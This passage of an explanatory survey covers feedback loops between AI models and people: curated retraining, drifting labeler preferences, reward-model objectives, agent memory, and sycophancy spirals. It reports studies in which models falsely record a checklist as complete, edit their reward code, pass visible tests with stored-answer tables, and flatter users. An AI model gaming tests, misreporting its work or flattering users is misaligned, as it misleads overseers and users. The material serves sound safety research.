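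There is a simple reason why reference data, meaning a fixed collection such as real photographs, limit how far the model can move. Selection among $K$ candidates can make an output at most $K$ times as common in one round. If a share $\eta$ of the training data consists of selected outputs and the rest is reference data, no output can ever exceed

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta K}$$

times its share of the reference data, provided the model starts there and $\eta$ is below $1/K$. With two candidates and $\eta = 25\%$, the limit is 1.5 times. This argument doesn't depend on the scores, so it still holds if people's preferences change in every round.

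### When preferences follow the outputs

Wei and colleagues let preferences move. They describe each output by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, scaled to length 1, and people's preferences by a list of weights $w_t$, which plays the part of the labeler's standard. An output's score is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights. Each round has four steps:

1. The model generates $K$ candidates.
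2. A person picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{\tau \cdot \text{score}}$. The number $\tau$ is the sharpness of choice. If one of two candidates scores 0.5 higher, people pick it 62% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 92% of the time at $\tau = 5$.
3. Developers train the next model on a mixture of selected outputs and reference data.
4. People's weights move a fraction $d$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

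In symbols, with $\bar\varphi$ for the average features,

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta\,p_t H_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = (1-d)\,w_t + d\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

If developers train only on selected outputs ($\eta = 1$), the feedback loop can end at any single item. The model then produces only that item, and people's weights match its features exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop ends at a given item if that item starts with a large enough advantage and no other item has the same features.

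Their proof requires a very large advantage. When items have no features in common, one item must already make up more than 87.5% of the outputs, and people's weights must already be close to its features. The proof therefore shows that a near-monopoly sustains itself, but not that a small early lead is enough, although simpler cases suggest that it often is.

An example with two items, A and B, shows what preference change adds. The items share no features, and people choose among very many candidates. The log odds of A over B then change by $\tau(w_A - w_B)$ in each round. Suppose the model produces A 90% of the time, but people give A's features a weight of $w_A = 0.4$ and B's a weight of $w_B = 0.6$, and $\tau = 1$.

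If preferences stay fixed, A's share falls in every round, and B overtakes it after 11 rounds. If preferences follow the outputs at $d = 0.1$, A's share falls only to 87%. People keep seeing A, and after three rounds they prefer it. A's share then rises until the model produces nothing else. At $d = 0.01$, preferences change too slowly to prevent B from overtaking A, which happens after 15 rounds. When the model initially favors a different item than people do, the speed of preference change can determine which item becomes dominant.

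### How much reference data is enough

Reference data can remove this dependence on the start. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and people's preferences approach the same equilibrium from every starting point if

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

Here $L_p$ limits how strongly a change in the model's outputs can affect the selected data, and $L_w$ limits the effect of a change in people's weights. As in the basic theorem of performative prediction, the condition ensures that each round brings any two starting points closer together.

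The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. At $\tau = 1$ it allows a selected share of only about 0.28%, and at $\tau = 5$ about one part in ten billion. If people chose at random ($\tau = 0$), it would still require $\eta$ to be below one sixth, even though any amount of reference data would be enough because random choice favours no item.

The two-item example gives an idea of how much room is left. With an even reference collection, it has a single equilibrium whenever $\eta$ is at most $1/(1+\tau/2)$:

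| Choice sharpness $\tau$ | General proof covers selected shares below | Two-item example has one equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | any share below 100% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 29% |

Above the limit, the outcome again depends on the starting point. At $\tau = 5$ and $\eta = 50\%$, A settles at 73% of the outputs if people favoured it at first and at 27% if they favoured B. With fixed preferences and very many candidates, there would be only one equilibrium at any $\eta$ below 100%, so the second equilibrium in this example exists only because preferences follow the outputs.

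Neither limit depends on $d$. Slow preference change delays the outcome but doesn't reduce the amount of reference data needed to guarantee a single outcome.

In RLHF, the KL penalty can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of labelers who came to like the responses they saw most, a weak penalty allowed two stable outcomes, while a stronger penalty allowed only one.

### What the image experiment tested

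Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with an image model on CIFAR-10. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, a simulated selector picked 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. The features were a classifier's probabilities for the ten classes. The selector's choices were sharp ($\tau = 5$), and preferences moved by 1% of the gap per round ($d = 0.01$).

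The simulated preferences initially favored only airplanes. When the training data contained only selected images, airplanes rose from about 10% of the outputs to over 95%. When the preferences initially favored cats, cats came to dominate the outputs instead. A text version with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had similar results. When the selector preferred sports news, sports made up over 90% of the generated articles by the tenth round.

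These results provide little evidence about changing preferences. The researchers programmed the change, so the experiment can't show that people's preferences would follow a model's outputs. The programmed change also contributed little to the takeover, because the preferences were the same at the start as at the end. Raising $d$ to 0.3 slowed the takeover, because the early outputs were spread over ten classes and moving towards their average diluted the preference for airplanes.

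Fixed preferences are enough to produce the same collapse. Ferbach and colleagues had already run the experiment on CIFAR-10 with the same sharpness of 5 and a selector that always favoured airplanes, and airplanes took over within ten rounds. Airplanes also became steadily more common under a fixed preference in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025). A better test of preference change would start with a model that mostly produces cats and a selector that prefers airplanes. Fixed and changing preferences could then lead to different winners, as in the two-item example.

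The runs with reference data call for similar caution. When the training data was 90% real photographs and 10% selected outputs, the classes stayed close to equal whether preferences started on airplanes or on cats. That 10% is about a billion times the share the proof allows at that sharpness. But the photographs alone gave each class 9% of the training data, so no class could have exceeded 19%, whatever the selector preferred.

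Wei and colleagues describe the two runs as reaching a similar equilibrium, but only the outputs were similar. At $d = 0.01$, the initial preferences still have 82% of their weight after 20 rounds, so one simulated population still mainly wanted airplanes and the other cats. The experiment shows that plenty of reference data keeps a model's outputs varied, but it was too short to show whether preferences would converge.

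### Choosing the reference data

Developers can choose reference data to protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each. They assumed that real images of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as images of airplanes or cars. Their algorithm set the selected share at 67% and chose a reference collection in which each protected class made up 24.3%. Since 24.3% of the remaining 33% is 8%, the reference data alone meet the minimum, however preferences change.

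At round 20, the four classes were between 8.4% and 11.3%. An evenly mixed reference collection met the target only when the selected share was reduced to 20%, which cost about 50% more. However, the cheaper design's reference collection contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing prevented them from disappearing.

The guarantee also assumes that a model reproduces its training data exactly, which GPT-2 didn't do. When the researchers trained it only on an equal mixture of four news topics, its articles were unevenly distributed across those topics. They adjusted the design for this, but world news still reached 14.0%, below the 15% target.

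*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model when an attacker had manipulated which outputs were selected.

In preference training, human-written answers or responses from an older policy could serve the same purpose as reference data. Either would keep the policy's responses varied, but wouldn't directly prevent labelers' standards from changing, because labelers adapt to what they read. Old comparisons would slow the effect of that change on the reward model, whether or not the change was welcome.

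### If people tired of familiar outputs

Wei and colleagues consider only preferences that move towards what people see, but people can also get bored with what they see, as with the opening joke in the earlier example. The two-item example shows how different the result could be, but it is calculated from an assumed rule and isn't evidence that labelers behave this way.

Suppose people's preference for A over B moves towards B's share of the outputs minus A's, so that the rarer item becomes more attractive. At $\tau = 5$ and $d = 0.1$, with no reference data, the model swings between A and B. Each full swing takes about 12 rounds and is about half as large as the one before, until the model settles on an even mixture. If people tire of an item immediately ($d = 1$), the swings never die out, and the model alternates between producing 86% A in one round and 86% B in the next.

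Boredom could also hide a real difference in quality. Suppose people who have seen neither item recently would pick A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2 at $\tau = 5$. As A becomes more common, boredom reduces its appeal, until its advantage disappears when A makes up 60% of outputs. Labelers then split evenly between A and B, and a reward model fitted to their choices would score them equally. That would be harmless if A and B were two styles of joke, but not if A were the correct answer and B a common mistake.

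The two assumptions therefore lead to opposite problems. If people grow to like what they see, the loop can lose variety and keep an inferior answer. If they tire of it, the loop preserves variety, possibly including answers that people would reject without that earlier exposure. Labelers might do both, growing to like a certain structure while tiring of a stock phrase. The human evidence described earlier doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

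### Two models that learn from each other's outputs

People's selections can also affect models they weren't meant for, because developers train on text and images from other companies' models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each learn from real data, their own outputs and the other model's outputs. They prove that both models settle at a single stable point if each one's training data contain enough real data. Their assumptions, which include a strongly convex loss, resemble those of performative prediction.

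At that point, adding more selected data can make a model worse by its own users' standard. Suppose a text model and an image model learn from each other. Users like warm captions and don't care about detail. A larger share of selected captions directly raises warmth by 1 and lowers detail by 1. The image model learns from the captions and the text model from the images, so each change returns in the next round in altered form:

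$$\text{warmth} \leftarrow 1 - \tfrac17\,\text{warmth} + \tfrac37\,\text{detail}, \qquad \text{detail} \leftarrow -1 + \tfrac37\,\text{warmth} + \tfrac57\,\text{detail}.$$

After one round, warmth is up by 1. But the loss of detail keeps reducing warmth, and by the sixth round the gain is gone. The process settles with warmth down by 1 and detail down by 5. A developer who checked only the first round would conclude that the extra selection worked. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, but with their numbers, repeated training would move away from the stable point. The example here has weaker links between the models and does settle.

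They also found a reversal in an experiment with two image models, one whose simulated users preferred warm colours and one whose simulated users preferred cool ones. Half of each model's training data were real photographs and half were selected images. The researchers then raised the share of selected images for the warm model to 60%. This improved the warm model's score when up to 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it when the cool model supplied more.

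The simulated users' tastes never changed, so the reversal came entirely from the exchange of data. If people used both products and adapted to both, their tastes might converge and reduce the conflict, but the study doesn't cover this. Wei and colleagues list the case of several groups with different preferences as an open problem.

Exchanged data can also have effects that a developer's usual tests miss. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model, meant for summarising long articles, only on short texts from a paraphrasing model. They trained the paraphrasing model only on long articles. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other model's inputs rose.

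### Users who leave

A model can change the average preference in its data without changing anyone's mind, if the people it serves badly stop using it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, using language models that continue news articles. Right-leaning articles represented the well-served group and left-leaning articles the badly served one. Over three rounds, the researchers reduced the badly served group's share of prompts from 40% to 22%, and in each round they fine-tuned the latest model on its own continuations.

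When the researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on its own text, the share of continuations that a classifier labeled right-leaning rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. When they trained it on real articles with the same changing proportions, the share rose only to 59.8%. Most of the first increase therefore came from using the model's own text.

It is doubtful that the users' departures had any effect. When the researchers kept the two groups' shares constant in a control with an older model, Llama 2-7B, the right-leaning share reached 74.6%, compared with 74.0% when the badly served group shrank. The departures also followed a fixed schedule, so the group would have shrunk just as quickly if the model had served it well. A real test of the loop would make each group's share depend on how well the model served it in the previous round.

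A narrowing gap between groups can be misleading too. In a mathematics task, Wang and colleagues treated easy and hard problems as the two groups. The accuracy gap between them shrank over the rounds, but so did overall accuracy.

The result closest to preference training came from a version that used DPO. Over three rounds, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3%, while the quality of the text improved. But an automatic measure of text quality, which didn't factor in political leaning, determined which continuation won each comparison, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the users who stayed made the comparisons.

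## Feedback loops inside a conversation or an agent's run

In the loops described so far, a model's outputs feed back through training. They can also feed back within minutes, as text the same model reads before its next attempt. The weights stay fixed, but the outputs can keep improving on whatever measure the model is shown.

### How a model with fixed weights can optimise

Suppose a library asks a language model to write posts advertising a lecture on local history. After each post, a program adds the number of clicks to the model's context and prompts it to write a better one.

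| Attempt | Opening | Clicks | Readers who found it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The date and topic | 40 | 95% |
| 2 | A question about an odd street name | 90 | 95% |
| 3 | A "secret" the council supposedly hid | 210 | 40% |

Write $h_t$ for the record of attempts and reactions so far. The model draws its next post from

$$y_{t+1} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid x, h_t).$$

The policy $\pi$ never changes, but the model's posts do because $h_t$ grows. This is an *in-context feedback loop*. The second post gets more clicks and is no worse otherwise. The third gets more clicks by misleading people, a side effect that clicks don't measure. This is *in-context reward hacking*, and the click count alone can't distinguish it from the earlier improvement.

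A team led by Alexander Pan ran a similar loop with tweets, using simulated people to supply the reactions. Tweets rewritten for engagement also became more toxic. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a paper by a different team (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), describes the experiment.

The measure itself can also be wrong. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) describes a coding model that received an incorrect test result, rewrote its program to match that result, and then failed all but one of the hidden tests.

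A feedback loop inside a conversation or an agent's run differs from one in training mainly in its speed and how long its effects last. Stored memory, which a program adds to later contexts, falls between the two.

| | Within one context | With a stored memory | Through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model reads | Notes added to later contexts | The weights |
| Reactions needed | One | One | Usually thousands |
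| Time to take effect | Seconds or minutes | By the next similar task | Days or weeks |
| Who is affected | This conversation or run | Later tasks that use the memory | Everyone who uses the new model |
| What ends it | The context closes | Someone edits the memory | More training, or withdrawal |

Training averages over many people's reactions, so one odd judgement has little influence, but within a conversation or an agent's run, a single reaction can redirect everything that follows. There is also no KL penalty there to keep the outputs close to a reference policy. A developer who tests a model only on opening messages would miss these effects.

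### Reflection after a low score

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models a task they could pass only by cheating. The model had to find a checklist for an expensive experiment and record whether every item was complete. Some items assigned to the model were incomplete, and it was too late to do them. Recording this honestly earned a reward of −1, while falsely recording that every item was complete earned 1. After a low reward, the model saw its score, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again in the same context.

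The smallest model, gpt-4o-mini, never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts. With reflection, it cheated in 2% of runs. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the increase. Zero cases in 10,000 implies a true rate of at most about 0.03%, and at that rate the model would need nearly 70 separate attempts to have a 2% chance of cheating at least once. The other models' cheating rates went from just above 0% to as much as 97%, and the more capable models needed fewer reflections.

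These rates show that a model's behaviour on a first attempt can be a poor guide to its behaviour after several low scores. Honest work was never rewarded here, so we can't infer from the rates how often a model would cheat if honest work were rewarded too.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained gpt-4o-mini on four tasks in order of severity, starting with agreeing with a user's philosophical views and ending with the checklist. At each stage they generated attempts and fine-tuned the model on those with high rewards. One version allowed up to five attempts with reflection, and the other allowed one. Both could generate the same amount of text.

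Reflection produced fewer training examples of the mildest behaviour, 71 to 91 per run compared with 282 to 336 without it, because each series of attempts used more text. But two of the three single-attempt runs had to stop before the checklist tasks because they had yielded too few examples of cheating to train on, while only one of the three reflection runs stopped early.

The final test, taken without reflection, was a task absent from training in which the model could edit the code that calculated its reward. Models from two of the three reflection runs rarely did so, and models from the single-attempt runs never did. This difference in frequency is weak evidence because the experiment used one small model and three runs per method. But the experiment shows how behaviour can move from the context into the weights. Training kept the successful attempt and dropped the failures before it,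 so the model learned to start with a strategy it had first found only after several tries.

### A judge that shares the writer's context

In McKee-Reid's tasks the score rewarded cheating from the start, but Pan and colleagues studied a loop in which the score began as a fair measure of quality. They used 23 college application essays written by students. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model graded the essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Human annotators with a background in the humanities graded every version against the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

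GPT-3.5's scores for its own rewrites rose well above the human scores, which fell for the last version. In one published example, the first rewrite mostly paraphrased the student's sentences, but the model raised its score for detail from 5 to 8. On average, the two sets of scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 graded each version without seeing the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the loop and not simply from using a model as a judge. When the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier versions, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three versions than with one. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of versions.

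Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. That would explain the result, but each condition had 23 essays, so a gap that isn't statistically significant could still be fairly large. GPT-4 showed less inflation, and human scores rose for its later versions of the essays.

### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Researchers can measure more clearly whether an improvement is real when the agent writes code, because they can run tests that the agent hasn't seen. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) used this approach with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. In 43 tasks, an agent tried to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The agent saw the kernel's speed in isolation, while the researchers also measured how fast a complete model trained with it.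 In ten other tasks, the agent improved an algorithm using some of the test cases, and the researchers scored it on the full set.

In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The problem grew with the number of steps. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of visible successes and the share of real ones widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

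The study uses the term "reward hacking" broadly, to cover all of these cases. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, an agent that makes it 1.5 times as fast hasn't exploited anything, but training speeds up by less than 1%, and measurement noise or the overhead of integrating the new kernel could easily cancel that gain. Other edits were plainly illegitimate, such as turning off gradient calculation, without which a model cannot learn.

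When the agent was asked to check its own history for exploits after every improvement, the exploit rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm problems. Some of that rise may be chance, since there were only ten algorithm problems.

In *SpecBench*, the same team (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) then tested agents on 30 larger projects, from a file parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features that the instructions already required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

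In one run, an agent wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it and discarded the compiler because the table had the higher visible score. Part of the optimisation therefore happened outside the model, in the ordinary program that decided which attempt to build on.

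Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database project, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

Loops of this kind don't always increase cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software around a model, and the researchers kept the versions with the best grades. On kernel tasks not used in the grading, later versions cheated less often than earlier ones. The researchers couldn't identify which changes were responsible.

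### Agents that keep their memories

The loop normally ends when the context closes, but many agents now save notes for later. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, a customer-service agent with fixed weights searches a memory of past interactions before it completes a task and can save new lessons for future agents.

An agent's memory can preserve a misleading measure of success. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe an agent whose memory links refunds with high customer ratings, and which starts offering refunds that nobody requested. They wrote 40 test cases of this type in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the actions that had earned good ratings, at the expense of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the result shows how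 models use misleading memories, not how often such memories arise. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents filled their memories with their own successful attempts, and unsafe behaviour rose sharply across 11 models.

Memory can also have side effects on unrelated tasks. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies for fixing software bugs over three rounds. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They compared the agent with and without the strategies, so the longer prompt could have caused the drop, rather than the content of the strategies.

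Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, compared the effects of neutral notes and notes about a user's personality, such as being impatient or careful with money. The personality notes led agents to choose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases where the trait should have made no difference, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes.

Agents often have to grade their own memories because nobody tells them whether they succeeded. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, show how this favours mistakes. Suppose an agent has stored $R$ right answers with a score of 1 and $W$ wrong ones with a score of $q$, and retrieves memories with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$. The share of retrieved memories that are wrong is then

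$$\frac{W e^{q/T}}{W e^{q/T} + R\,e^{1/T}}.$$

With 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and $T=0.5$, wrong answers make up 1.5% of what the agent retrieves if it grades honestly ($q=0$) and 10% if it gives its mistakes full marks. Even if it retrieves memories only by their similarity to the task, it may trust a mistake more because of the high score beside it. The formula describes the memory at one moment, but the problem grows when a retrieved mistake leads to another wrong answer, which the agent also grades highly and saves.

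Using a stronger model to regrade the memories didn't reliably help, because it tended to make the same errors as the agent. Pan and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the inflated essay scores. Evidence from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, is more useful because its errors differ from the model's.

Grading errors did modest harm in their test on database queries. An agent without memory got 52.4% right, one with self-graded memory 54.0%, and one with corrected grades 56.9%, so flawed memory was still slightly better than none. Other studies found worse results as notes accumulated. *Hippo* (2026) reports that performance can eventually drop below that of an agent without memory if nothing reorganises the notes. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), lessons helped with similar tasks but lowered performance on others, especially when the lessons were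 broad.

### When the reaction comes from a person

The user can change too. If she objects to a reply and the next one agrees with her more, she may become more confident and state her opinion more strongly, which can lead the model to agree even more.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. The chatbot then reports one of its two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. She assumes that it picked impartially, so each report multiplies the odds she gives to the side it supports by 1.5. Once one side is 12 reports ahead, she is over 99% sure of it.

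An agreeable reply supports whatever the user has just said, with invented evidence if necessary. If a user is already convinced of the false answer and always states it, impartial replies would slowly move her towards the truth, since 60% of them support it. But if more than one reply in six is agreeable, most replies support her error, and on average she becomes surer of it. If the chatbot may report only true evidence, the threshold rises to about 42%. Agreeable replies can still mislead her because the chatbot can choose between two true pieces of evidence, and at least one of them favours the false answer 64% of the time.

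Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of agreeableness. When every reply was agreeable, half the users became convinced of the false answer. To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, they also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, whatever the user had said. This chatbot misled fewer users at every level. Warning users that the chatbot might be agreeable reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

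The researchers cite an estimate that leading chatbots are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of replies, which is above both thresholds. That figure should be read with care because *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes tests by Fanous and colleagues in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Real users also have other sources of information and don't update their beliefs by a formula.

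Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice about conflicts in which the person asking had been in the wrong, and measured the share of replies that didn't suggest that person was at fault. Adding a short profile of the student, drawn from these chats, raised the share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. Adding the full conversations instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference.

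GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after unrelated conversations written by another model, so a longer context can sometimes make a model more agreeable without containing any information about the user. Pressure within a conversation also matters. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to unsupported medical claims in 8.69% of multi-turn conversations, compared with 1.99% of single exchanges.

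*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises experiments showing that brief chats with agreeable AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people rated the agreeable replies as better. But agreement doesn't necessarily make people switch sides. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% after one that always agreed and 31% after a balanced one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found no significant difference between four chatbot personas in how often people changed their opinions, although the direction of the changes differed.

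Over longer periods, sycophantic AI may affect more than people's opinions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Agreeable AI made participants feel good at the time, but they became less satisfied with their contact with other people. Given a choice, most preferred the agreeable AI because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better.

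In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the most extreme cases, analysing 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The study included only people who reported harm, so it can't show how common such cases are or whether the sycophancy caused the delusions.

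These studies mostly measure one direction of the loop at a time. Chandra's control could be adapted to measure the whole loop in people. Half of the participants would talk to a chatbot that agrees with what they have just said, and the other half would receive the same number of supportive and critical replies in an order unrelated to their statements. If the first group's beliefs moved further apart than the second group's, the loop would be responsible.

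### How logs carry the loop into training

A conversation log contains a user's reaction to a reply and the messages that came before that reply, which the chatbot's earlier replies helped to shape. Suppose a user plans to leave her job to sell candles. The chatbot mentions the financial risk, she objects, and it replies that her passion will carry her through. She gives that reply a thumbs-up. If a developer trains on this log, the prompt includes her objection, and the approved response is the one in which the chatbot gave in.

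If many logs are like this, the reward model learns that giving in after an objection earns approval. The next policy may then leave the risk out of its first reply, much as gpt-4o-mini learned to cheat without reflection. New logs would contain fewer cautious replies, and therefore less evidence of how users respond to them. The thumbs-up signal behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update was vulnerable to the same problem.

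Long conversations can also dominate the data. If 90 users each send 5 messages and 10 users each send 50, those 10 users supply 500 of the 950 messages, or 53%. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. A developer who samples messages at random would therefore collect too many from such conversations, even without using any ratings. Sampling the same number of messages from each user would fix the imbalance, but those messages would still reflect what the chatbot had said earlier.

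Agents' logs can also enter training. *ENGRAM* (2026) lists several methods that update an agent's weights from its experience, and others that train models to revise their work after a failed attempt. The second kind could strengthen the loop itself, because a model that learns from reliable test results to respond quickly to feedback may respond just as quickly to a mistaken test or a flattered user's approval.

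It is unknown how much of this effect survives in models trained on real users' logs. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model on replies to opening messages and another on as many replies from late in conversations, using the same users and the same kind of rating. If the second copy agreed more with new users' opening messages, it would have learned from the late replies a habit of agreeing that developed during those earlier conversations.

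## Which standard should count after a labeler has changed

A labeler joins a company that retrains its model every few weeks. At first she prefers plain answers that admit where they are unsure. After a year of reading the model's answers, she prefers confident ones with headings and bold text, even on the same pairs she judged in her first week. If fatigue, new guidelines and other explanations don't account for the change, her standard has drifted. The developers now have two conflicting sets of labels from the same person. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should align with the earlier preference, the later one or neither. Better measurement can't settle this, because both sets may accurately record what she preferred at the time.

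### Eight ways to score a change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which a fixed reward function scores an agent's actions. In their version, the actions can also change the person's reward function, so an objective has to specify which reward function scores each action. Write $w_t$ for the labeler's standard in round $t$, and $R_w(a)$ for the score that standard $w$ gives to answer $a$. Over $T$ rounds, three of the candidates are

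$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{w_0}(a_t) \;\text{(initial)}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{w_t}(a_t) \;\text{(real-time)}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{w_T}(a_t) \;\text{(final)}.$$

An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Under the labeler's earlier standard, a plain answer scores 2 points and a confident one scores 0. Under her later standard, they score 1 and 4. Training lasts three rounds, and she starts with the earlier standard. After a round of confident answers she holds the later standard, and after a round of plain answers she holds the earlier one. Giving plain answers counts as doing nothing, and without the model she would have kept her earlier standard.

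| Objective | Standard that scores the answers | Always plain | Always confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The one she starts with | 6 | 0 |
| Real-time reward | The one she has in each round | 6 | 8 |
| Final reward | The one she ends with | 6 | 12 |
| Myopic reward | Her current one, for one round only | 2 | 0 |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the model | 6 | 0 |
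| Constrained real-time | Her current one, but the policy must not alter how it develops | 6 | ruled out |
| Privileged reward | One that the developers consider correct | depends | depends |
| ParetoUD | Every standard she could come to have | passes | fails |

Real-time and final reward both favour changing the labeler. Under real-time reward, the policy loses 2 points in the first round and more than recovers them later. Under final reward, a single round is enough, because she scores the answer that changed her by her new standard. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF closest to final reward, since labelers judge a response after reading it, and anything in it that wins them over counts in its favour. They suggest this may help explain sycophancy. If each response counts as a single step, ordinary RLHF also resembles myopic reward.

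Initial reward protects the labeler's earlier standard, but it ignores what she has learned since. Suppose she learned over the year that headings help a worried parent find the right dose of a medicine. Initial reward would still score headings by the standard she held before she knew this. It can also lock in a bad standard. If the developers first measure her preferences after she has drifted, the "initial" standard is the one that favours confident answers, and the policy has an incentive to bring her back to it whenever she changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining the reward model may not help, because the person may restate the preference that the system has given her.

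Using the initial reward as the standard doesn't even reliably prevent influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that helps him become one turns him into someone who hates being a poet.

Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward allow only changes that would have happened anyway, so they give up any improvement in the labeler that only the model could have brought about. Myopic reward removes the incentive to change her for later reward, but it uses her current standard, which after the year favors confident answers by 4 points to 1. It can also favor influence that raises reward immediately, such as clickbait that later loses a website its readers' trust.

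Privileged reward requires the developers to decide which standard is correct, and they may do this without noticing when they pool old and new labels. If the scores above are Bradley-Terry scores, the labeler picks the plain answer 88% of the time under her earlier standard and 5% under her later one. In an equal mixture of the two sets of labels, the plain answer wins 46% of the time. A reward model fitted to the mixture gives the two answers nearly equal scores, although she clearly preferred one of them under each standard. Keeping old comparisons helps correct a reward model's errors when the labeler's standard is fixed, but here it produces an unintended compromise between her two standards.

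ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every standard. It then excludes any of these policies if another of them scores higher under some standard and no lower under the rest. Often only doing nothing passes. But suppose the model could also write an answer that has clear headings and keeps the plain answer's caveats, and this answer scores 2.5 under the earlier standard and 2 under the later one. It scores higher than the plain answer under both, so the developers could adopt the better layout without deciding whether the labeler's new taste for confidence is legitimate.

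### Why the mathematics can't choose

Carroll and colleagues give two examples with identical numbers. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who will then be glad to see conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge tired Diana into exercising, and once she has more energy she will be glad of the nudges. Most people would object to the first and many would welcome the second, but an objective that uses only the numbers treats them alike. The labeler's numbers are just as ambiguous, since they could fit someone who has learned what makes an answer easy to use or someone who has learned to trust a tone of voice.

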